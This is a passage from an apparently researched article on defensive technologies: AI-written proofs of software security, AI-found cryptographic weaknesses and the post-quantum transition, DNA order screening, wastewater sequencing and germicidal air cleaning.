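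Several programs therefore aim to convert old code. In 2024 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced TRACTOR, a program to automatically translate C into Rust as good as a skilled programmer would write. The Great Refactor, a 2025 proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would use AI to secure 100 million lines of important open-source code by 2030. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has since introduced a project to build a C-to-Rust translator, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET.

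Translating C into Rust is difficult because C allows techniques that Rust forbids. A translator can keep these techniques by marking parts of the new program "unsafe", which switches off some of Rust's protections, but a program full of unsafe sections is little better than the original. The new version may also behave slightly differently, and other programs may depend on the old behavior.

### What a proof rules out

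Formal verification can show that a program will never attempt to access memory outside the space set aside for it. Suppose a server stores short messages in a buffer, a row of 16 slots numbered 0 to 15. Each message consists of its length, n, followed by its text.

```
store(n, text):
    if n > 16: reject the message
    for i = 0, 1, ..., n - 1:
        buffer[i] = text[i]
```

The goal is to prove that the program never writes outside slots 0 to 15. The program copies text only if n is at most 16, and i starts at 0 and never exceeds n − 1, which is at most 15. Every write therefore stays inside the buffer, whatever the message contains. If the programmer had mistakenly let i reach n, the proof would fail, because a message with n = 16 would write to slot 16.

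Tests can't give this assurance for most programs. A 10-byte input has 2⁸⁰ possible values, and a computer that tried a million every second would need nearly 40 billion years to finish.

Even so, the program in the example can leak private data. An attacker can send a three-character message but give its length as 16. The program will then copy 13 more characters from whatever lies next to the message in memory, perhaps part of a password. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only where the program writes, not where it reads. A similar mistake caused Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let attackers read private data from many of the world's web servers. To prevent such leaks, the programmer would have to add a check that the text really has n characters and prove a second property about where the program reads.

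### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system for security-critical uses. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4's 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, or about half a working day per line of C. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

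AI models are well suited to this work. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely, so people don't need to read the proof, but they do need to read the statement it proves.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and a company called Theorem started with libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs "fuzz tests", which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. They turned the expected result of each test into a statement about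 every possible input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote proofs of these statements for a checker called Rocq.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and OpenNET give the limits of the guarantee:

| | Inside the guarantee | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What runs when 239 fuzz tests call the 123 libraries | Functions that these tests never reach |
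| Inputs | Any input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Result | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check | Wrong answers that cause no such failure |
| Computer | A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory | Faulty hardware and other types of processor |
| Program | One complete file that does one thing at a time | Programs that run several tasks at once or load shared code when they start |

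The work took a few weeks. OpenNET reports that the proofs contain about 180 million lines. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person per year, writing that many would have taken 18,000 person-years, although people would probably have found shorter proofs.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. It wrote fixes for them, in some cases so that it could complete a proof. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs, along with the statements Claude could not prove, so that others can check them.

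The team also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows the method's published specification. This is a stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, because a compression program could run without crashing and still corrupt every file.

### What the proofs leave out

Most people don't run software under the conditions in the table. Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the processor families in nearly all personal computers, servers and phones. RISC-V is simpler to reason about. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that a routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V library Anthropic used and 316 in the x86 version Leip's team had to verify.

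The security firm Zellic, where Leip works, and its partner V12 have published what they believe is the first proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary x86 program under Linux. The proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash while starting up. Leip and colleagues started work only in mid-September, so they may extend the proof quickly. Claude's bug fixes can help users on any processor, but the guarantees don't yet apply to the copies most people run.

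Every verified program also relies on unverified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a version of zlib that had been verified in Lean, which is both a proof checker and a programming language. The tests found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover the runtime.

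Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing what to prove is now harder than proving it. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model describe a program formally and got 16 sets of fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it doesn't show that the program is correct, because the model may have described the wrong behavior. The same problem arose when Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal description of the language. To check the interpreter against real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known exceptions.

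Neither Rust nor a proof that software won't crash prevents logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. For example, a shop's website might run without crashing but show any customer's address to anyone who changed a number in the link. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. A proof could rule out the website's bug, but only if someone first wrote down who may see which address.

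Proofs about software also assume that the hardware works as described. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same part of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighboring parts it has no permission to access. A proof also cannot stop a caller from tricking an employee into revealing a password.

These limits favor starting with small programs that many others depend on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and making concrete plans to get people to adopt the results. Those plans matter as much as the proofs, because a verified library does not protect a water plant whose operator never updates its software. An operator who does install the library will not need another patch for the flaws it rules out.

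### HAWK: a flaw in the mathematics

A program can follow its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed. Almost all encryption in everyday use relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are too hard for an attacker to solve. Nobody has proved this, so their confidence comes from years of failed attempts to solve the problems.

HAWK was a new digital signature method intended to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on it in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an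 expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped the model manage the project.

HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker has to work out how to turn one grid into another that looks different but has the same structure. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether that could be done for HAWK. Two of the AI agents working on the problem considered the idea. One dismissed it too early, but the other found a symmetry that worked.

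The attack roughly halves the effective length of a HAWK key, the secret number that protects a signature. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected number of steps needed to find the key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com.

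The flaw in HAWK did no harm because nobody was using the scheme yet. Standards bodies hold long public competitions to find such flaws early. In an earlier competition, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. But the HAWK case showed that a non-expert with $100,000 could now find a flaw that specialists had missed, and many of the methods already in use have had less scrutiny than HAWK.

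Checking AI's mathematical discoveries can also take much longer than making them. Mythos Preview took a week to improve the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The attack does not affect the full version of AES.

### The December 2026 findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The companies didn't name the methods, but they said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's NCSC had confirmed that the discovery was genuine and concerned methods now in use.

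A weakness of this kind affects every correct version of a method, so programmers have to replace the method rather than repair their code. Replacements already exist. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began a competition for "post-quantum" methods in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers that nobody has yet built. It published the first finished standards in 2024. They rely on different mathematics and don't have the weaknesses that the AI models found.

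This is one of the best arguments for building defenses early. NIST's competition took eight years, and if cryptographers had waited for proof of a danger, they would only now be starting to look for replacements. They also didn't need to predict the danger correctly, since the standards turned out to be useful against a threat they weren't designed for.

Anthropic published its HAWK attack in full, but both companies are withholding the December methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and strengthened safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Publishing the HAWK attack endangered nobody, but publishing a method that works on existing systems could help attackers long before everyone had switched. Switching would take far longer than the 90 days the software industry usually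 allows before disclosure.

Secrecy makes the switch harder to plan, because operators can't tell which of their systems are most at risk and outside experts can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The secrecy also may not last long. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if two teams found the same ones within months of each other, a third could too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

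### Installing the replacement everywhere

On December 2, the National Security Agency called for an immediate move to the post-quantum standards. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the call, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

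Most organizations will find this harder. They first have to find every place they use the old methods, including inside products bought from other companies. Then they have to update the software, issue new keys and certificates, and replace any equipment that can't run the new methods.

Encryption also needs both ends of a connection to use the same method. If 80% of browsers and 80% of websites have switched to a new method, and the two are matched at random, only 64% of connections use it (0.8 × 0.8), and the rest fall back on the old one. As long as a website still accepts the old method, an attacker who can interfere with a connection may be able to make an updated browser use it. The website's owner therefore eventually has to switch the old method off, which locks out visitors who haven't updated.

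Switching to stronger encryption can't protect messages that attackers have already copied. Someone who recorded encrypted traffic in 2025 can decrypt it once they can break the old method. For data that must stay secret for decades, such as medical records, every month of delay adds to what an attacker may eventually read.

The new standards could turn out to have flaws, as HAWK and SIKE did. Engineers can reduce this risk by encrypting data with an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also design systems that make the next change of method faster.

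Devices with the old method built into their chips are the hardest to fix. An electricity meter, for instance, may accept any software update that carries its maker's signature. If attackers learned to forge that signature, they could install their own software on the meter. The maker could not fix this with an ordinary update because the signature check is built into the hardware, so someone would have to visit and replace each meter.

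## Screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early

The human body can't be rewritten to remove its vulnerabilities the way software can, so much of biological defense consists of preventing people from making dangerous pathogens and detecting outbreaks quickly. Both tasks increasingly depend on reading genetic sequences. Companies that make DNA check what their customers order, and laboratories search sewage for viruses that doctors have not reported. Order checks are much further along, and in November 2026 the United States attached penalties to them for the first time.

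Screening restricts access to synthetic DNA, and a customer who fails the check can still use any AI model. The check works the same way whether the customer got the idea from a model, a textbook or a colleague, so it still works after someone publishes a model's weights.

### Checking the order and the customer

A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code is often short. The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 genetic letters, or bases, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. Scientists can build some viruses from DNA ordered from a company. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), the team that first built poliovirus this way, in 2002, spent $300,000, and the DNA would now cost less than $1,000.

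AI can supply knowledge but not DNA. In a trial that IFP describes, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though the novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Newer models are much stronger, and IFP expects later trials to find an effect.

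Those authors work for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening, so they have a stake in it. They and their research partners compared DNA orders with more than 200 other points where someone could block an attack, and found none of the others as promising. Nearly every method of engineering a pathogen requires made-to-order DNA. DNA orders also reveal more about a buyer's purpose than orders for general equipment such as pipettes, because few people have a reason to order part of the smallpox genome.

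Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of known sequences. If the closest match belongs to a harmful pathogen, a specialist at the company reviews the order, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. The company also checks the customer's employer, publications and presence on sanctions lists. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a viral gene, so the company needs to know who the customer is and why they want the sequence.

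Comparing sequences is cheap, and several free programs do it. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the AI-assisted check would add about 1% to the cost.

### How many suppliers have to screen

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade. The group includes some of the largest companies, so the share of DNA that gets screened is probably higher than the share of suppliers that screen. The share of suppliers matters more, because an attacker needs only one willing seller, which can be a small one. IFP's authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. They also cite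 a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed the study's methods, but IFP's authors say unpublished tests support its general finding.

IFP's target for 2030 is that more than 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A simplified calculation shows why a much lower share would achieve little. Suppose an attacker chooses suppliers at random, a share c of them screen, and screening catches a dangerous order with probability e. One order gets through with probability

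1 − c × e

If screening covers 80% of orders and catches 90% of the dangerous ones it covers, a dangerous order has a 28% chance of getting through, compared with 82% at 20% coverage. Refusing orders is not enough even at 80% coverage, because an attacker who places three orders has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Suppliers therefore have to report suspicious customers too. If the police arrest half of the people whose orders are caught and the rest keep trying, an attacker's chance of eventually getting an order through is 44% at 80% coverage and 90% at 20% coverage.

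IFP's own model also counts attackers who give up before ordering anything. In that model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

IFP argues that screening can deter people even with partial coverage, and compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for finding stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional who steals 100 cars has an 87% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, while someone who needs a single DNA order faces the risk only once or a few times.

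About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. IFP estimates that 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. If every American and EU supplier screened orders and nobody else did, coverage would be 36%, well short of the range where IFP's model shows large gains. Adding China's suppliers would raise it to 69%. Some Chinese companies already screen, and import rules could reach others, but that range is very hard to reach without China.

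### The rules in 2026

US policy on screening DNA orders began with voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it let suppliers certify their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

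*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that NIST, the standards agency, has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep order records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole university.

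If someone does release an engineered pathogen, investigators will also be able to search the records for whoever ordered matching DNA years earlier.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. They must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an article based on reporting by *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the requirement applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer trade-ins for old ones but don't have to.

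The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, certified or not. Many suppliers may choose to screen all their customers, since they need certification to sell to universities. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought better screening software so that its customers could qualify for American grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, likewise expects screening to spread abroad because suppliers want access to the American market. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has no such reason to pay for screening.

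Certification may also help attackers a little. IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use them to avoid screening. But researchers need a way to find out which suppliers are certified, and attackers could use it too. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove the problem. Senator Tom Cotton introduced such a bill in January 2026, and a House bill followed in August, but Congress has passed neither.

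Britain relies on guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which sets out what the government expects of suppliers and buyers. Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

The European Union does not yet legally require screening of DNA orders. Its proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for high-risk products and benchtop machines. According to PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act Explained*, the proposal dates from December 16, 2025, and final adoption was expected in late 2026 or 2027.

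RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared three ways to regulate European suppliers and estimated the yearly benefit of each after costs:

| Approach | Estimated net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| A condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
| A legal duty for all suppliers | €4.6 billion |

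The new American policy resembles the middle option, which RAND estimates would provide about a quarter of the benefit of a legal duty. Sentinel Bio helped fund the study, and such estimates depend on guesses about how often rare disasters happen. The ranking of the options is more believable than the amounts because it follows from the same point about coverage that IFP makes.

### Disguised sequences and short fragments

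Software that looks for close matches can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in its database. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used AI design tools to produce variants of harmful proteins on a computer and ran the DNA sequences that encode them through suppliers' screening software, which failed to flag thousands of the variants.

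The researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch and published their results in *Science* only after suppliers had begun to use it. As with Project Glasswing, defenders had a repair ready before the flaw became public. The researchers kept the flaw quiet for about two years, from Microsoft's first internal report on it in October 2023 until the paper appeared in October 2025. The patched programs caught on average about 97% of the variants that the team judged most likely to still work, but the patch doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen orders.

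The computer tests also don't show that the variants would have been harmful. IFP reports that when researchers made similarly altered versions of a few harmless proteins, the altered proteins did not reliably keep their function. In June 2026, IFP therefore considered disguised sequences a less urgent problem than suppliers that don't screen orders at all.

Better AI has since increased concern about screening. Sentinel Bio's Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. AI can also help defenders. New screening programs try to predict what a protein does instead of what it looks like. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can recognize them, though this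 helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds a watermark.

Short DNA fragments may be a bigger problem. Laboratories are getting better at joining them into long pieces, and up to five times as many companies make fragments as make whole genes. A fragment's purpose is harder to identify, and if a customer divides an order among several suppliers, none of them sees all of it. Some software can screen fragments of only 30 bases with few false alarms. Recognizing a divided order also requires competing companies to share information, and work on a common clearinghouse has only begun.

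Monrad and colleagues, who have spent years promoting the screening of gene-length orders, now consider it insufficient by itself and say they would give it a lower priority if it became less reliable. They are starting work on other controls, such as checks at contract laboratories and at collections of live pathogens. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter an existing organism without ordering its whole genome. Screening still makes an attack harder, especially for people with little skill, but because of its gaps, health officials also need to be able to detect an attack that has already happened.

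### Reading everything in the sewage

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many cities tested their wastewater for the coronavirus. These tests look for a sequence chosen in advance, so they miss a new virus.

Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens without a list of targets chosen in advance. A laboratory extracts all the genetic material in a sample, and a machine reads millions or billions of short fragments. Software then sorts the fragments, most of which come from bacteria, by what they resemble. Analysts can look for fragments of a known virus joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there, which may be a sign of engineering. They can also look for any sequence, even an unfamiliar one, that becomes more common week after week in several places.

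The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, is trying to make this routine. The amount of sequencing needed depends on the share of a sample's genetic material that comes from the virus. That share varies with laboratory methods and with how much local sewers dilute the sample. For illustration, assume that in a week when 1% of local people catch a virus, one fragment in 4 million comes from the virus under good conditions and one in 2 billion under bad ones.

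The cost would vary just as much. Suppose a laboratory needs 100 fragments of a virus to be confident that the virus is present, and sequencing costs $1 per million fragments. To detect the virus when 0.1% of people catch it in a week, a laboratory under good conditions would have to read 4 billion fragments per sample. That would cost $4,000 per sample, or about $208,000 a year for one treatment plant sampled weekly. Under bad conditions, a single sample would cost $2 million. If conditions differ this much, better sample preparation could save far more than cheaper machines.

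Chemical probes can cut the cost by pulling chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. This works well for viruses related to the ones the probes target. However, it can make the method less sensitive to unexpected viruses, and detecting those is the main reason to use the method.

The Observatory's network reaches only a small part of the American population. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a far larger wastewater program, but it mainly tests for known pathogens. The CDC has also collected nasal swabs from arriving travelers and wastewater from aircraft, which can reveal a virus from a country that does no monitoring of its own. Britain has used metagenomic sequencing on samples from hospital patients with serious lung infections. These samples contain much more of the virus than sewage does, but this method can detect a virus only after someone is sick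 enough to go to the hospital.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard group, treats Covid-19 as a stress test that American monitoring failed and argues for systems that are always ready. Programs that governments start in an emergency and drop afterwards will not be running when the next outbreak begins.

### What ten days can buy

If infections double every three days, an epidemic takes about ten days to grow tenfold:

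3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 days

A system that detects a virus when 0.1% of people have caught it therefore gives ten days more warning than one that detects it at 1%. In an epidemic this fast, about 80% of everyone infected so far caught the virus in the past week, so the weekly figures above give a reasonable estimate of cost. Under the good conditions assumed for those figures, the extra ten days of warning would cost about $187,000 a year per treatment plant.

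Early detection depends on speed as well as sensitivity, because the virus keeps spreading while the sample travels to the laboratory and is analyzed.

| Infections double every | Warning gained by detection at 0.1% instead of 1% | Growth while the laboratory takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6.6 days | 11-fold |
| 3 days | 10 days | 5-fold |
| 7 days | 23 days | 2-fold |
| 30 days | 100 days | 1.2-fold |

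In a city of one million people where infections double every three days, a sample taken when 0.1% of residents had been infected would lead to an alarm after about 5,000 people had caught the virus. If the sample were taken at 1%, the alarm would come after about 50,000 infections. Cutting three days from the laboratory's work would halve either number, and may well be cheaper than doubling the amount of sequencing.

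Ten days is enough time to design a specific test from the virus's sequence, warn hospitals, hand out stored masks and ask people to stay home. If these measures bring the reproduction number below 1, meaning each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, starting ten days sooner results in roughly a tenth as many infections and deaths. If they only slow the virus a little, most people eventually catch it anyway, and starting sooner mainly delays the infections and deaths by ten days.

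Ten days is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and any stockpile would need to have been bought beforehand. Contact tracers usually couldn't stop the outbreak either, because 5,000 cases in one city would overwhelm most tracing teams.

Doctors may also notice a severe disease first. If 5% of infected people need hospital care within days, 1,000 infections in the same city would put about 50 people in the hospital with the same unusual illness. Doctors in Wuhan raised the alarm about Covid-19 in December 2019 over a few dozen patients. Sequencing helps much less in such cases than when the illness is mild at first, looks like flu, or appears long after infection.

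### False alarms, blind spots and inaction

The threat of a slow-acting virus is one of the best reasons to monitor sewage. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981, because people usually felt well for years after they caught it. Sequencing sewage can detect a virus without waiting for symptoms. The table shows that better sensitivity gains the most time against a virus that spreads slowly. But sewage monitoring works only if infected people shed enough of the virus into sewage, and some viruses mostly stay in the blood or inside cells. Officials may also find it hard to justify drastic measures against a virus that hasn't yet made anyone ill.

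False alarms would be common without a second check. A network that tested weekly samples from 50 treatment plants, or 2,600 samples a year, and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would raise about 2.6 false alarms a year. If a real engineered outbreak happened once in 20 years, officials would see about 52 false alarms for each real one and would soon ignore them. To check an alarm, a laboratory can sequence another sample, and other plants can run a cheap test for the suspicious sequence. If only one false alarm in 100 passed this check, the network would wrongly alert officials about once in 38 years. The check would use up a few of the ten days.

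Gaps in coverage also delay detection. About a fifth of American homes use septic tanks, and many cities in poorer countries have few sewers. If an outbreak starts somewhere without monitoring and takes ten days longer to reach the same level in a monitored city, the advantage of the more sensitive system is lost. A virus that spreads well between people will probably reach large airports and the cities around them early, so sampling there should help, though it won't help the town where the outbreak began.

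An attacker could also release a pathogen in several places at once. Releasing it in ten cities instead of one would cause ten times as many initial infections, equivalent to losing ten days. Detection might become easier, because the attack would be more likely to hit a city with monitoring. But the response would be much harder, because the cities could not lend each other nurses and equipment, and closing roads or airports around one outbreak would not contain the other nine.

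Inaction can waste more time than any of these problems. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments took no strong measures until the middle of March. That delay of about six weeks was more than four times the extra warning that a tenfold improvement in sensitivity would provide. Health agencies could shorten such delays by deciding in advance which evidence triggers which step. They could start with cheap steps such as extra testing, rather than having to justify closing a city based on a few hundred genetic fragments found in sewage. Gronvall similarly calls DNA screening one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals.

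## Clean air, protective equipment and fast vaccines

Most medical tools for stopping an outbreak work against a single pathogen, and scientists can't tailor a vaccine to a new virus until someone has sequenced it. But a school can install air filters years before anyone knows what will cause the next epidemic. Buterin's d/acc favors defenses like these partly for that reason, and partly because people can use them without waiting for a central authority to act.

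Buterin's model is the 19th-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. Clean water protected people against many diseases at once, without any daily effort on their part. He hopes clean indoor air will stop many airborne epidemics from starting. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*, which announces a $500 million philanthropic fund, makes the same comparison. It estimates that healthy people spend 15 to 25 days a year with a cold, flu or similar infection, so cleaner air would be useful even if nobody released an engineered virus.

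### Ventilation, filters and germicidal light

People with a respiratory infection breathe out tiny droplets that can float around a room. Ventilation replaces the indoor air with outdoor air. Filtration pushes the indoor air through fibers that trap the droplets. Germicidal light damages the viruses inside the floating droplets so they can no longer infect anyone.

Engineers rate all three in air changes per hour. One air change is as much clean air as the room holds, and a lamp's rating is the amount of ventilation that would get rid of live virus equally fast. If an infected person stays in a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of live virus settles at about

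C = S / (V × (v + f + u))

where S is the amount of virus the person releases per hour, V is the room's volume, and v, f and u are the air changes from ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light. A classroom that has two air changes an hour and gains three more from filters therefore has 60% less virus in the air. Another three would remove only 38% of what remained.

Older germicidal lamps produce ultraviolet light at 254 nanometers. This wavelength irritates skin and can cause cancer, according to Works in Progress' *Seeing the light*, so installers aim the lamps across the room above people's heads. Installers can also put the lamps inside ventilation ducts. A commenter in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* thinks people overlook this cheap option, though it cleans only the air that passes through the ducts.

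Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light, usually 222 nanometers. The outer layer of dead skin absorbs most of it before it reaches living cells. A far-UVC lamp can therefore shine directly into an occupied room and disinfect the air between two people talking.

### Trials in chambers, hospitals and schools

In 2022, researchers tested far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber containing airborne bacteria. *Exploring Far-UVC* reports that the lamps cut the concentration by 98.4%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour. *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, an article in Works in Progress, notes that the CDC recommends at least five for workplaces and that American operating rooms need only 20. The article's author works for Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that studies and promotes far-UVC.

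The 98.4% reduction depends on how poorly ventilated the chamber was. By the formula above, a room with three air changes an hour that gains the equivalent of 184 more from the lamps keeps 3/187 of its airborne bacteria, or 1.6%. In an operating room with 20 air changes an hour, the same lamps would cut the concentration by about 90%.

Filters have also done well at removing viruses from real rooms. At a hospital in Cambridge, England, researchers found the coronavirus in the air of a Covid ward on all five days before they switched on portable filters, on none of the five days while the filters were running, and on four of the five days after they switched them off.

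It is harder to show that germicidal lamps prevent illness, and the best evidence concerns the older kind. In Lima, researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed air piped out while lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. In and around Philadelphia, lamps in classrooms seemed to greatly reduce the spread of measles in 1941. But a later trial in rural New York schools found little benefit, probably because the children infected each other on the school bus. In a recent randomized trial in four Australian nursing homes, residents had 9% fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference that could be due to chance.

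Clean air is hard to test in trials because people also catch viruses elsewhere, such as on the school bus. Treating one building may therefore have little effect on how often they get sick, even if the equipment works perfectly. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* describes far-UVC germicidal light as promising but its real-world effectiveness as uncertain. Blueprint Biosecurity's research program includes the first large randomized trial of far-UVC, in about 50 real-world settings, according to Longterm Wiki.

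### Safety and cost

*Seeing the light* calls far-UVC harmless to humans, which goes further than the evidence. The longest skin study used mice. According to slides published by the FDA, the American drug regulator, researchers gave 96 hairless mice various doses, including none, for eight hours a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks, and found no sign that the light caused skin cancer. Nobody has followed people who spent decades under these lamps. A meeting described in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Evaluating the health and policy implications of Far-UV technology* also discussed effects on the eyes and lungs.

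The lamps also turn a little oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other indoor chemicals to form fine particles. Researchers have measured these pollutants in a Baltimore hotel room and in a New York conference room with only 1.3 air changes an hour. Ozone builds up most in badly ventilated rooms, which are also the rooms where the lamps would remove the most virus. It therefore makes sense to improve ventilation before installing the lamps, or at least at the same time.

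Far-UVC fixtures have typically cost about $2,000. According to Aerolamp's *Make and sell UVC disinfectant lamps*, the company sells one for $500, mass production might bring the price below $200, and the lamp should last for up to five years of daily use. A school with 30 classrooms that bought one lamp per classroom would pay $15,000, or $3,000 a year if the lamps lasted five years. Two portable filters per classroom at an assumed $250 each would also cost $15,000, plus electricity and replacement filters, and teachers tend to switch off noisy machines. Aerolamp claims that far-UVC could reduce transmission up to ten times as much per dollar as portable filters, but it sells the lamps, and the claim is based on early models and field studies.

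Buyers have little reason to spend even $15,000 now. Intercept found that they don't consider indoor air urgent between pandemics, can't measure what they would gain, and have trouble comparing products because no accepted standards exist for testing manufacturers' claims. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) also lists upfront cost as an obstacle for hospitals, although preliminary analyses suggest far-UVC could be very cost-effective.

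### Respirators for essential workers

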